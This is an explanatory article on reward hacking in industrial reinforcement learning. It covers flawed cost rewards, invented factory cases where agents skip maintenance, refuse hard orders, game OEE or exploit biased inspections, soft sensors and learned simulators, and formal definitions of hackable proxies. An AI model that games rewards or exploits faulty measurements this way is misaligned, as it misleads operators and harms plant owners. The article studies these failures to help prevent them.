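None of the nine rewards was for a factory. The *Industrial Benchmark*, a simulation from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, is closer to one. Hein, Depeweg and colleagues designed it from their experience with systems such as gas and wind turbines (*A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems*, 2017). It has the same kinds of difficulty as those systems, including delayed effects, noisy readings and internal states that the agent can't observe, but it doesn't copy any real machine.

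The agent adjusts three settings, called velocity, gain and shift, which each run from 0 to 100. A fourth number, the setpoint, also affects the machine, but the agent can't change it. At each step the simulation returns the machine's consumption $c$ (of power or fuel, for example) and its fatigue $f$, and the reward is

$$r = -c - 3f$$

The two goals conflict, because lowering velocity or gain reduces the operating cost but increases fatigue.

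The team writes that in the real tasks behind the benchmark, the reward function was always known, but in some cases engineers had to adjust it before it properly expressed the goal. The team doesn't say what was wrong with the earlier versions, but the remark is first-hand evidence that reward formulas for industrial equipment aren't always right the first time.

### Does a reward for low cost encourage idling?

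In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gu, Hernandez and colleagues at Liveline Technologies, an American company that automates manufacturing processes, argue that the benchmark's own reward is flawed. They say it encourages inaction because it contains only costs. This sounds plausible, since most machines use little energy when they stand still. But the team supports the claim only by citing a general study of learning algorithms, and doesn't report training an agent on the original reward.

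The equations from 2017 allow a check. The calculation below leaves out delay and noise. It also leaves out mis-calibration, a cost that depends on shift and setpoint but not on velocity, and a random amplification that can at most triple fatigue. The cost of one step is then

$$C = e^{(2p+4v+2.5g)/100} + \max\!\Big(0,\ \frac{30000}{5v+100} - 0.01g^2\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the setpoint, $v$ the velocity and $g$ the gain. The first term is the operating cost and the second is $3f$. With a setpoint of 50 and a gain of 0, the costs are as follows.

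| Velocity | Operating cost | Fatigue term ($3f$) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 300 | 303 |
| 60 | 30 | 75 | 105 |
| 100 | 148 | 50 | 198 |

Idling has the highest total cost of the three, because fatigue in this simulation is highest at low velocity. The total cost is lowest at a velocity of about 56. Idling isn't the best choice at other setpoints and gains either, because raising velocity from 0 to 1 always cuts the fatigue term by about 14 and adds less than 4 to the operating cost. Even if the amplification tripled fatigue at velocity 60 and did not affect the idle machine, the total cost would be 255 for running and 303 for idling.

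Agents trained on the original reward didn't idle. Hein, Udluft and colleagues (2017) compared three learning methods in *Batch Reinforcement Learning on the Industrial Benchmark*. With the setpoint at 100, the best agents from two of the methods reduced velocity to about 35 and 38. The best agent from the third reduced it further, but kept varying it in a regular cycle.

The disagreement comes from the word "setpoint", which usually means a target in control engineering. Gu and colleagues use it that way and want the agent to move velocity from 50 to a setpoint of 70 and keep it there. In the 2017 papers, the setpoint is an external load, like the demand on a power plant or the wind on a turbine, and velocity doesn't have to match it.

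With the setpoint at 70 and gain at 0, the equation gives the lowest cost, about 116, at a velocity of 50, compared with 133 at a velocity of 70. An agent trained on the original reward would therefore probably fail Liveline's task by running too slowly, rather than by standing still. The original reward doesn't include the goal that Liveline added, but it isn't flawed for the task its designers had in mind.

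### Liveline's reward and hybrid controller

Gu and colleagues also reject a reward based only on the squared distance from the target, which they say encourages violent oscillation between extreme control actions. This objection is only partly convincing, because squared error is lowest when the output stays on the target, so the formula doesn't favour an output that swings around it. However, it doesn't penalise violent control actions on the way to the target.

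Their own reward combines the error with both costs:

$$R = -\left[\left(\frac{\text{setpoint} - \text{velocity}}{10}\right)^2 + 0.005\,c + 0.005\,f\right]$$

Without scaling, the squared error could reach about 4,900 while consumption was around 400, so consumption would have had little influence on a plain sum far from the target. In the new formula, missing the target by 10 lowers the reward by one point, as much as 200 units of consumption do. Missing it by 1 lowers the reward by a hundredth of a point, the same as 2 units of consumption. The formula therefore strongly rewards approaching the target, and consumption starts to matter once the agent is close.

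The team trained 50 agents with each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and DDPG). Every agent started from scratch, trained for 35,000 steps and ran one test of 200 steps. The TD3 and DDPG agents either succeeded or clearly failed, depending on the random starting point, while SAC's results varied widely.

These failures came from poor training rather than reward hacking, because both agents scored badly on their own reward formula. One TD3 agent drove velocity to 100 and kept it there. It lost 9 points a step on the error alone, while the best TD3 agent lost about 1 point a step in total. The DDPG agent that the paper shows in detail kept oscillating between extremes, although its reward included both costs.

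Gu and colleagues therefore kept only the best TD3 agent's strategy of setting gain as low and shift as high as possible. They fixed these two actions and controlled velocity with a proportional-integral (PI) controller, tuned by trying 100 combinations of its parameters.

| Controller | Return over 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Plain PID | −291.56 |
| Best TD3 agent | −204.92 |
| Hybrid of TD3 settings and PID | −203.46 |

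The hybrid did as well as the best of 50 TD3 agents, and a plant that used it wouldn't risk deploying a bad agent. The lower gain seems to account for the improvement. At a velocity and setpoint of 70, the operating cost is about 233 with gain at 50, its starting value in the 2017 experiments, and about 67 with gain at 0. An engineer might have found the benefit of lower gain by testing a few fixed values, without training 150 agents.

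The hybrid pushes shift to 100 and holds it there, which may be a mistake. According to the 2017 equations, this gives almost the highest mis-calibration penalty, about 31 extra units of consumption a step, whereas a shift near 58 would bring the penalty close to zero. At a weight of 0.005, the difference is 0.15 points a step, or up to 30 points over the test. If Liveline's simulation follows the published equations, the hybrid could do noticeably better. The agent may have missed the better setting because consumption had so little weight compared with the error.

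### Late orders, skipped maintenance and refused work

The next three cases are constructed, with made-up numbers, to show how ordinary factory measures can reward bad decisions.

In the first, a scheduling agent earns one point for each order it delivers on time. Its workstation can finish 10 orders a day, and 9 new orders arrive each morning, due that evening. After a breakdown, 10 orders are overdue. The agent could use its spare capacity to clear this backlog in ten days without making any other order late. But a late order earns nothing, so if there is even a small deduction for electricity use, the policy that earns the most reward is to leave the workstation idle for the last tenth of each day and never fill the overdue orders.

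Scoring the agent on the percentage of deliveries that are on time makes this worse, because delivering a late order lowers the score, for example from 9 out of 9 to 9 out of 10. A daily penalty for each overdue order until it is delivered would give the agent a reason to clear the backlog, provided the penalty was large enough to outweigh the cost of the electricity.

The second case concerns maintenance. Servicing a machine this week costs 500 euros and would prevent a breakdown that otherwise has a 60% chance of happening next week and would cost 2,000 euros. The service saves 1,200 euros on average, 700 more than it costs. But if the reward covers only this week, the agent loses 500 euros by servicing the machine and nothing by waiting, so it skips the service.

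A low discount factor can have the same effect even if the reward has no fixed horizon. Suppose the agent makes a decision every hour and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A loss 168 hours away then counts for about one fifty-millionth of its size, so the expected loss of 1,200 euros counts for far less than a cent. The service increases the discounted return only if $\gamma$ is at least about 0.995.

Adding maintenance costs to the reward doesn't necessarily help. *Reinforcement Learning based Condition-oriented Maintenance Scheduling for Flow Line Systems* (2021) compares a reward that counts only output with one that also includes the cost of maintenance. The designers scaled down the second reward's maintenance penalty because it would otherwise also have included the production lost during the work, and the agent might have learned just to wait.

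In the third case, a plant rewards its agent for low energy use per part and lets it refuse orders. Half the parts customers order are a standard type that takes 0.66 kWh each, and the other half are a hard alloy that takes 1.20 kWh. If the agent accepts everything, the average is 0.93 kWh per part. If it refuses the alloy, the average falls by 29% to 0.66 kWh because the difficult parts are excluded, as with the car on the ramp. The plant makes no part more efficiently and loses half its business. If a less efficient competitor then makes the alloy parts, total energy use rises.

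OEE has a similar weakness, because its formula leaves planned stops out of loading time. If an agent can book an hour of set-up as a planned stop, it can raise OEE without making any more parts. The energy measure is easier to fix. The plant can compare the energy used for each order with the normal figure for that type of part, so that the agent gains nothing by refusing hard orders.

### How many cases are public?

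Only one published study of a simulated factory appears to describe its agent's behaviour as reward hacking, and there seems to be no public case from a running plant.

The simulation comes from *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (Huck, Kaiser and colleagues, 2023), which aimed to find flaws in a mobile robot that delivers parts in car manufacturing. The agent controlled a simulated worker rather than any equipment, and looked for ways of walking that would make the robot hit the worker. A collision earned between 100 and 200 points, depending on the speeds. Without a collision, each step near the moving robot earned $e^{-d}$ points, where $d$ is the distance between the worker and the robot.

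When the agent received these points at every step, it often created many moments of medium risk instead of causing collisions. This is unsurprising, because each step at a distance of half a metre earns 0.61 points, so about 165 steps earn as much as the mildest collision if later points count in full. A collision also ended the run, so the agent could earn no more points.

The remedy was to reward the agent only at the end of each run, for the highest risk it had reached. With this reward, the agent found more collisions than random walking did in 24 of 27 set-ups, compared with 19 for the original reward. Here a sparse reward worked better than a dense one, the opposite of the result in the Munich scheduling study and the wafer factory.

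Two other simulations come close to reward hacking, although their papers don't use the term. The Opel agent that stood still may just have failed to learn, because a policy that finished products might have scored higher. The agent in the wafer factory did exploit a loophole in the rule for ending episodes by making extra unloadings, but orders waited less as a result, so this wasn't reward hacking.

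Changing a reward to close an anticipated loophole doesn't always help. In *Reinforcement Learning as an Improvement Heuristic for Real-World Production Scheduling* (2024), the agent improves a schedule by swapping pairs of jobs. Its designers worried that their first reward would discourage swaps that make the schedule worse for a while but lead to a better one later. They therefore tried a second reward, given only for beating the best schedule so far, with no penalty for making the schedule worse. It performed worse than the first.

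There are probably more cases than the published record suggests. A company has little reason to publicise an agent that ran its plant badly, and an engineer who notices the problem during development will usually correct the formula and treat the fix as part of tuning. The closest thing to a report from real industrial equipment is the one-sentence remark by Hein, Depeweg and colleagues about rewards that needed adjusting.

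## What happens when the quality measurement or the simulator is wrong?

A reward formula can match the owner's wishes exactly and still lead to bad operation, because the agent receives sensor readings, estimates and, during training, often simulator output instead of the true quantities. If these make a setting look better than it is, the agent will tend to move to that setting.

An engineer can tell a measurement or simulator error from a bad reward formula by recalculating the reward with true values, for example after fully inspecting a few batches. The error was in the inputs if the behaviour the owner wants now scores highest, and in the formula if the bad behaviour still scores highest.

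### Late and sampled quality data

Quality is usually the weakest input. Counters and electricity meters respond at once and miss very little. Temperature and flow sensors in a chemical plant are just as quick, but *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (2022) notes that plants can't measure every variable they need in real time. Chip factories typically measure only a sample of their wafers, the silicon discs that carry the chips, and only after a process step has ended, according to *Heterogeneous Domain Adaptation and Equipment Matching* (2023).

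Even an accurate result can mislead an agent if it comes late. Suppose the invented machine's software adds 1.50 euros for every part as soon as it is made, subtracts the cost of electricity, and deducts 5 euros for each defective part when the laboratory reports it. Without a delay, this is the usual profit formula. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour and a delay of two hours, only 81% of the deduction counts, and the agent scores slightly higher at speed 100 than at 80, even though the true profit is higher at 80. The software can avoid this by holding back each hour's reward until the results for that hour's parts are in.

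Random sampling does less harm. An inspector who checks one part in ten finds no defects in 85% of hours at speed 80 and in 43% of hours at speed 100. The agent needs more hours to learn the difference, but the sample is not biased toward either speed.

A predictable sample is worse. Suppose inspectors check only the first hour of each eight-hour shift and apply its scrap rate to the whole shift. An agent that earns one point per good part and has the time as an input will run the machine at 80 parts an hour for the first hour and at 120 for the other seven. The records will show about 902 good parts a shift, when the machine made only about 708.

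### An inspection that misses half the defects

If the inspection covers every part on the invented machine but misses half the defective ones, the plant ships those as good parts. Customers then refuse to pay for them, and each one costs the plant another 20 euros in returns and replacements.

| Speed | Defects missed per hour | Measured good parts per hour | Measured profit (euros per hour) | True profit (euros per hour) |
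|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.3 | 59.7 | 80.9 | 73.4 |
| 80 | 0.8 | 79.2 | 105.6 | 85.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 96.0 | 116.0 | 16.0 |
| 120 | 15 | 105.0 | 86.6 | −288.4 |

With perfect inspection, the agent rewarded for good parts chose 100 and the agent rewarded for profit chose 80. With this imperfect inspection, the agent rewarded for good parts moves to 120, where the plant loses 288.40 euros an hour. The agent rewarded for profit moves to 100, where it reports a profit of 116 euros an hour but the plant earns only 16.

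The inspection misses the same share of defects at every speed, but the machine makes five times as many defects at speed 100 as at speed 80. Each missed defect inflates the measured profit by 25 euros, so the measured profit is 20 euros an hour too high at speed 80 and 100 euros an hour too high at speed 100. If the error had been 20 euros an hour at every speed, the agent would still have chosen the right speed.

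The agents run too fast even when the inspection misses fewer defects than this. The profit agent switches from speed 80 to 100 once the inspection misses more than 17.5% of defects, and the agent that counts good parts switches from 100 to 120 at about 9%. A limit on scrap doesn't help, because it relies on the same inspection. At speed 100, the measured scrap rate is 4%, which is within a 5% limit, but the true rate is 8%.

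### Soft sensors and virtual metrology

When a plant does not measure a quality value directly or in time, it can estimate the value with a model called a *soft sensor*. Chip-making engineers call this *virtual metrology*. They fit a model to past wafers for which they have both equipment readings and measured quality, then use it to predict the quality of unmeasured wafers from their readings. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) gives the usual motive, which is that physical measurement is costly and slow.

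*Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists film thickness and etch depth among the values that virtual metrology models predict. It notes that engineers can feed these predictions into run-to-run control, which adjusts a machine's settings between runs, so steering a process by estimates is well established. But the models have few measured wafers to learn from, and the process drifts away from the conditions in which engineers collected the data.

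According to the 2022 work on soft sensors in chemical plants, a soft sensor fitted to records can be very inaccurate in situations the records don't contain. Such situations are rare in a plant that runs much as it always has, but an agent will encounter them more often because it searches for settings that score better than the old ones.

Suppose a soft sensor estimates a powder's moisture from the temperature of the exhaust air, because hotter exhaust went with drier powder in past records. An agent that controls the fans might learn to raise the exhaust temperature by blowing more hot air past the powder. The estimated moisture would then fall further than the real moisture, and the agent would be rewarded for drying that hadn't happened. The soft sensor could have been accurate for years under the old controller, which never used the fans this way.

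### How an agent exploits a simulator

Plants rarely let an untrained agent experiment on real equipment. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes an alternative, *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the agent learns only from existing records. One common method uses the records to fit a model that predicts what the plant will do next, then trains the agent in this learned simulator.

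Suppose the invented machine's records cover only speeds of 60 and 80, and an engineer builds a simulator by fitting straight lines to them. The scrap rate rises from 1% at speed 60 to 2% at speed 80, so the simulator predicts 3% at speed 100 and 4% at 120. It predicts energy use the same way, giving 66 kWh at speed 100 and 80 kWh at 120. The simulator is exactly right at both recorded speeds, so it would pass any test against the records. But it predicts a profit of 140 euros an hour at speed 120, where the real machine earns 11.60, and an agent trained in it will choose 120.

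If the simulator had predicted far too much scrap at the higher speeds, the agent would have stayed at 80 and the error would have done no harm. An error attracts the agent to a setting only if it makes that setting look better than it is. The agent therefore tends to choose overrated settings, even if the simulator's errors average zero. If ten untried settings would each earn 100 euros an hour, and a model's predictions are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 10 euros, the setting that looks best will, on average, appear to earn about 115. The gap between predicted and actual earnings grows as the agent searches more settings.

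*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ on the real plant and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

On the invented machine, "always 80" and "always 120" are such a pair. The paper proves that on large sets of policies, exploitation is essentially unavoidable unless the simulator ranks the policies in their exact real-world order. Limiting the choice to a short list doesn't guarantee safety either. The definition is strict, though, since one wrongly ordered pair counts as exploitation even if both policies are poor and the difference between them is tiny. Using a looser definition that ignores small losses, the paper derives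 a safe horizon, which is the number of steps the agent can plan ahead without exploiting the simulator.

A simulator can also be wrong without the agent exploiting its errors. *Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares an agent trained on a real hydraulic actuator with one trained only in a learned simulation of it. On the real actuator, the two did about equally well on the slowest test signal, but the simulation-trained agent's errors were 13% to 17% larger on the other three. There is no sign that this agent had found a loophole; it had learned to control a simulated machine that differed slightly from the real one. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) reports a more serious case, in which a poor model produced a controller that did well in simulation but failed in physical experiments. That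 could also be ordinary model error.

To tell the two apart, an engineer can compare predicted with actual returns for both the old and new policies. If the predictions are about equally wrong for both, the model is simply inaccurate. If they are accurate for the old policy but far too high for the new one, the agent has probably exploited the model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) makes part of this comparison for a simulated two-link pendulum that has to swing itself upright. Predicted and actual returns differed little over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The paper suggests this was because the agent planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step.

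### Offline learning on the Industrial Benchmark

In *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2020) warn that a policy may exploit wrong reward estimates in regions the data don't cover, so that it looks excellent in the model but does very badly on the real system. The researchers, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tested offline learning on the Industrial Benchmark, the simulation in which an agent adjusts velocity, gain and shift to keep consumption and fatigue low.

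The 16 data sets contained 100,000 steps each. Three controllers produced 15 of them: a bad one that pushes all three settings to 100, a mediocre one that pushes them to 25, and an optimised one. At each step, a random action replaced the controller's choice with a probability of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the data set. The sixteenth data set contained only random actions.

The team's method, called MOOSE, works in four steps:

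1. It fits several neural networks to the data, each of which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the same data. The autoencoder reconstructs familiar combinations of state and action well and unfamiliar ones badly.
3. It runs a candidate policy through the predictive networks. This gives an estimated return $R$, which leans towards the most pessimistic network, and a penalty $P$, the sum of the reconstruction errors along the way.
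4. It changes the policy to increase $\lambda R - (1-\lambda)P$, where $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

The team then ran the finished policies in the benchmark itself. The table shows the scores for the data sets with 20% random actions. Scores closer to zero are better. Each score is the tenth percentile for policies from the end of training, so only a tenth of them did worse. DDPG is an ordinary algorithm that does nothing to keep the agent close to the recorded data, while BCQ restricts the agent to actions that resemble the recorded ones.

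| Controller behind the data | DDPG | BCQ | MOOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −383 | −286 | −126 |
| Mediocre | −960 | −77 | −77 |
| Optimised | −382 | −61 | −60 |

MOOSE had the best score on 14 of the 16 data sets. When DDPG learned from mediocre or optimised controllers, it did far worse than they did, as one would expect from an agent that overrates actions it has no data on.

The quality of the data mattered as much as the method. When MOOSE learned from data generated by the bad controller with no random actions, it scored −322, because the data contained almost nothing better to learn from. With 80% random actions it scored −73. Entirely random data gave −64, close to the results from the optimised controller. A real plant would hardly ever run at random for 100,000 steps, so its operating records probably resemble the poorer data sets.

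In a second study, *Behavior Constraining in Weight Space for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Swazinna, Udluft and colleagues replaced the penalty with a fixed limit. They first trained a small neural network to imitate the controller that generated the data. They then searched for a better policy among networks of the same design, allowing no weight to move more than a distance $d$ from its value in the imitation. To judge each candidate, they used four learned models to predict 100 steps ahead and took the lowest of the four predicted rewards at every step.

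This simpler method beat MOOSE and the other algorithms on 14 of the 16 data sets. On the data from the bad controller without random actions, it scored −134, against −311 for MOOSE in the same study. But on one data set from the mediocre controller it scored −243, while MOOSE scored between −64 and −83 on the data sets from that controller and the random one. Staying near the old policy makes the model's estimates more trustworthy but doesn't guarantee that they are right. The method's performance also depends on $d$, which an engineer has to choose without trying the policies on the plant.

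Neither study shows how often exploitation would have happened without protection, because neither tested its own method with the protection removed. DDPG is the closest to an unprotected version of MOOSE, but the two differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the protection.

### A reactor start-up with the safeguard removed

Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) did run that comparison in *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, using a simulated reactor that makes a polymer. The controller has to start the reactor, bring the polymer to its target concentration and hold the temperature at 350 kelvin. Every half hour it sets the coolant temperature and the feed of initiator (the chemical that starts the reaction). The data came from 100 start-ups under ordinary PI controllers, in which the coolant stayed between 340.1 and 344.4 kelvin.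 The new controller could set the coolant anywhere from 280 to 400 kelvin.

The method builds on *HOFLON* (2025), which also learns from old start-ups. From the records, a statistical model called a Gaussian process learns to predict the return that will follow each action. It gives a best estimate $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, which is small near the data and large far from them. The controller picks the action with the highest value of

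$$\mu - \kappa\sigma$$

after a small deduction for abrupt changes. The number $\kappa$ sets how cautious it is. At zero, the controller ignores the uncertainty.

Each setting of $\kappa$ had 15 runs, which combined five versions of the model with three sequences of measurement noise. Thirteen of the 15 runs with $\kappa = 0$ failed. In these, the controller raised the coolant temperature to 400 kelvin, after a median of about 10 hours, and the reaction ran away to above 550 kelvin. With $\kappa = 3$, no runs failed, the temperature never exceeded 355.7 kelvin, and even the worst run had a higher reward than the best of the 100 recorded start-ups.

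Far from its data, this Gaussian process predicts the average return in the records. That is a sensible default for a forecast, but it gave a coolant temperature nobody had tried the same predicted return as an average moment in an ordinary start-up. The controller could therefore favor untried actions whenever the familiar ones had lower predicted returns.

Testing the model on recorded data would not have revealed the danger. Chan and colleagues tried a second version of the Gaussian process, which explained 97.9% of the variation in returns on start-ups held back from training, compared with 97.8% for the first. The first version ran without failures at every tested value of $\kappa$ from 0.5 up, but the second stayed within the data only once $\kappa$ reached about 3.

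This is the clearest industrial example of an agent exploiting a learned model, but the reactor was simulated, and only the measurement noise varied between runs. The team also chose $\kappa = 3$ using the same noise sequences as in the reported results. That probably matters little for the first version, because lower values of $\kappa$ also worked well.

### Learned models on real plants

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes similar precautions in a system that recommends settings for coal-fired power stations in China. The researchers trained a simulator on one to two years of records and used it to supplement the real data. Before the agent learned from a simulated step, the software added small random errors to the simulator's inputs and discarded the step if this changed the prediction a lot. If a remaining step was unlike the records, the software reduced its reward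 by dividing it by a number greater than 1.

Dividing the reward works only because the reward in this system is always positive. The Industrial Benchmark's reward is negative, so dividing it would bring it closer to zero and make unfamiliar situations more attractive to the agent.

At one power station, operators followed the agent's recommendations in tests of 1 to 1.5 hours. Combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52%, 0.31% and 0.48% at three levels of output. The team estimates that a gain of half a percent saves a large unit more than 4,000 tons of coal a year. But these were short before-and-after tests, and the team didn't compare the gains with the simulator's predictions.

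*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites energy savings of 14–21% from offline reinforcement learning in a working data centre. Learning from records can therefore save energy on real equipment, but the saving alone doesn't show whether the model had predicted a larger one.

Recent work on wastewater treatment tests simulators rather than agents. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) reports that a learned simulator predicted a full-scale plant's behavior 1,000 steps ahead more accurately than the alternatives tested. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (2026) uses two years of data from a plant near Copenhagen and reserves the latest period for testing. Such tests can only check predictions for actions that the operators took. To judge other actions, the second paper had to use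 a conventional wastewater simulator in place of the real plant.

The records used for the cooling agent that Luo and colleagues tested in real buildings had the same gap. The old rule-based controller always reacted in the same way, so many settings had hardly ever changed. Networks trained on these records often predicted energy use from the state of the building alone, which matched the records well but was of little use for choosing settings. The team found the problem by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. The agent's optimization had not led it to this model error.

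### Have industrial agents exploited a faulty sensor or simulator?

The closest case on real equipment is the same cooling agent's 47°F chiller setting, which kept the main supply sensor's reading exactly at its limit. Luo and colleagues found that the temperature sensors in these plants drifted and that recalibrating them could make their readings jump suddenly, so either sensor could have been faulty. If the main sensor was faulty, the agent was exploiting its error rather than correcting for an error in the other sensor.

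*Transfer learning for process design with reinforcement learning* (2023) describes an agent that designs chemical plants in a simulator. Its best design earned a positive reward, but the paper calls it far from a realistic engineering solution, partly because it placed three reactors of the same type in a row. The agent may have exploited a weakness in the simulation, or the reward may have left out something an engineer would consider.

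There seems to be no public case of an agent exploiting a soft sensor or virtual metrology in a working factory, so the powder dryer example remains hypothetical. Other fields have more documented cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, including one system that sought out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game so that it would appear to have succeeded. Game researchers can replay a suspicious episode to see what happened, but a factory that relies on a soft sensor may have no other measurement of the same part, so an agent could exploit the estimate for a long time before a customer complained.

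## When does optimising a proxy stop serving the real objective?

Even with perfect sensors and an exact simulator, the reward in a factory is still a proxy. To study when a proxy fails, researchers treat the intended objective as a second reward function, the *true reward*, which they assume exists even if nobody can write it down. An agent then has a proxy return and a true return, and the proxy stops serving the objective when raising the first lowers the second.

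### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Write $J(\pi)$ for the true return of a policy $\pi$ and $\tilde J(\pi)$ for its return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$\tilde J(\pi') > \tilde J(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi') < J(\pi)$$

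If there is no such pair, they are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return. (The definition of an exploitable simulator has the same form, with a wrong model in place of a wrong reward.)

On the invented machine, total parts and profit are unhackable while the agent can choose only speeds 60 and 80, because running an hour at 80 instead of 60 raises both. They become hackable once an upgrade adds speed 100, as in the earlier example. Capping the speed at 80 would make total parts a safe reward again.

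The central theorem concerns processes with a finite number of states and actions. It covers all stationary policies, which choose each action with a probability that depends only on the current state. If two rewards are unhackable on this whole set, then at least one of these statements is true:

- One of the rewards is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.
- The rewards are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order, including ties.

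A proxy is unhackable only if it scores all policies equally or ranks them exactly as the true reward does. The paper's abstract mentions only the first exception, but the theorem needs both.

The reason is that a return is a sum of rewards weighted by how often the policy collects them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are these visit counts. Policies with the same return under a given reward lie on a flat surface. If two rewards rank policies differently, their surfaces meet at an angle, and near the crossing a policy can be better on one reward and worse on the other. The set of all stationary policies has no gaps, so it always contains such a policy.

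A small pricing error on the invented machine is enough to produce one, for example if the engineer charges 5 euros for each scrapped part instead of 3.50.

| Speed | Profit (euros per hour) | Reward with scrap at 5 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 79.4 | 78.5 |
| 80 | 101.6 | 99.2 |
| 100 | 96.0 | 84.0 |
| 120 | 11.6 | −33.4 |

The reward and profit columns rank the speeds in the same order: 80, 100, 60, 120. But running at 80 for 91% of hours and at 120 for the rest scores higher on reward than always running at 100 (87.3 against 84.0) and lower on profit (93.5 against 96.0).

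Such a mixture exists because speed 100 lies 94% of the way from the worst speed to the best under profit, but 89% under the faulty reward. Any mixture that picks the best speed with a probability between those two figures, and the worst speed otherwise, ranks below speed 100 under profit and above it under the faulty reward. Skalse and colleagues use this argument for policies with a memory, which can pick one way of running at the start and stick to it. Stationary policies generally can't do that, so the theorem about them needs the longer geometric proof.

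The result is much less restrictive for a finite set of policies. As long as at least two of the policies have different visit counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. If the invented machine must stay at one of its four speeds, any scrap price from 2.625 to about 5.74 euros is unhackable. At the upper limit, speeds 60 and 100 tie even though their profits differ, and any higher price would rank them in the wrong order. If the agent can mix all four speeds freely, only a price of 3.50 euros is unhackable.

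The theorem also guarantees a reversal among policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, and among policies that are nearly deterministic. The harm can be tiny, though. With scrap at 5 euros, the reward is higher for an agent that spends 1% of its time at 60 and the rest at 80 than for one that spends 2% at 100 and the rest at 80. On the real objective, the second agent is better by 11 cents an hour.

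Leaving a goal out of the reward is sometimes safe. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that chooses which of three equally important rooms to clean. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable, but a reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because the robot scores more for the attic alone than for the other two rooms together, even though cleaning both is worth more. Roughly, the omitted goals must together matter less than any single goal that stays in. By that standard, a plant could perhaps ignore the cost of cleaning fluid, but not scrap and electricity.

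### Proxies that hold only under past operation

Engineers usually choose a measure because it has gone along with good results in the past, not because it would work for every conceivable policy. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, such as the way operators have run the plant so far. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

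Suppose the invented machine has run at 60 for half the time and at 80 for the other half, for an average profit of 90.50 euros an hour. In these records, more parts always went with more profit, so the correlation is 1. But an agent that maximises total parts will run the machine at 120 and earn 11.60 euros an hour. The owner could not infer from the correlation at 60 and 80 what would happen at speeds the machine had never run at.

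The proposed remedy is to penalise departure from the base policy. Write $R$ for the true reward, $\tilde R$ for the proxy and $\pi_0$ for the base policy. Here $J$ is an average reward per step, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{J(\pi,R)-J(\pi_0,R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R)-J(\pi_0,\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

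On the left is the improvement in the true reward, which nobody can measure. On the right is the improvement in the proxy, minus a penalty. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the old one's:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\!\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

where $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time, discounted, that a policy spends on action $a$ in state $s$. If an agent always does something that the base policy did half the time, $\chi^2$ is 1. If the base policy did it 1% of the time, $\chi^2$ is 99. The bound applies only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never did. The agent should therefore maximise

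$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

When the records contain only 60 and 80, the penalty is zero because $r$ is 1. Only the condition on untried actions then restricts the policy. It excludes 100 and 120, so the best allowed policy is to always choose 80.

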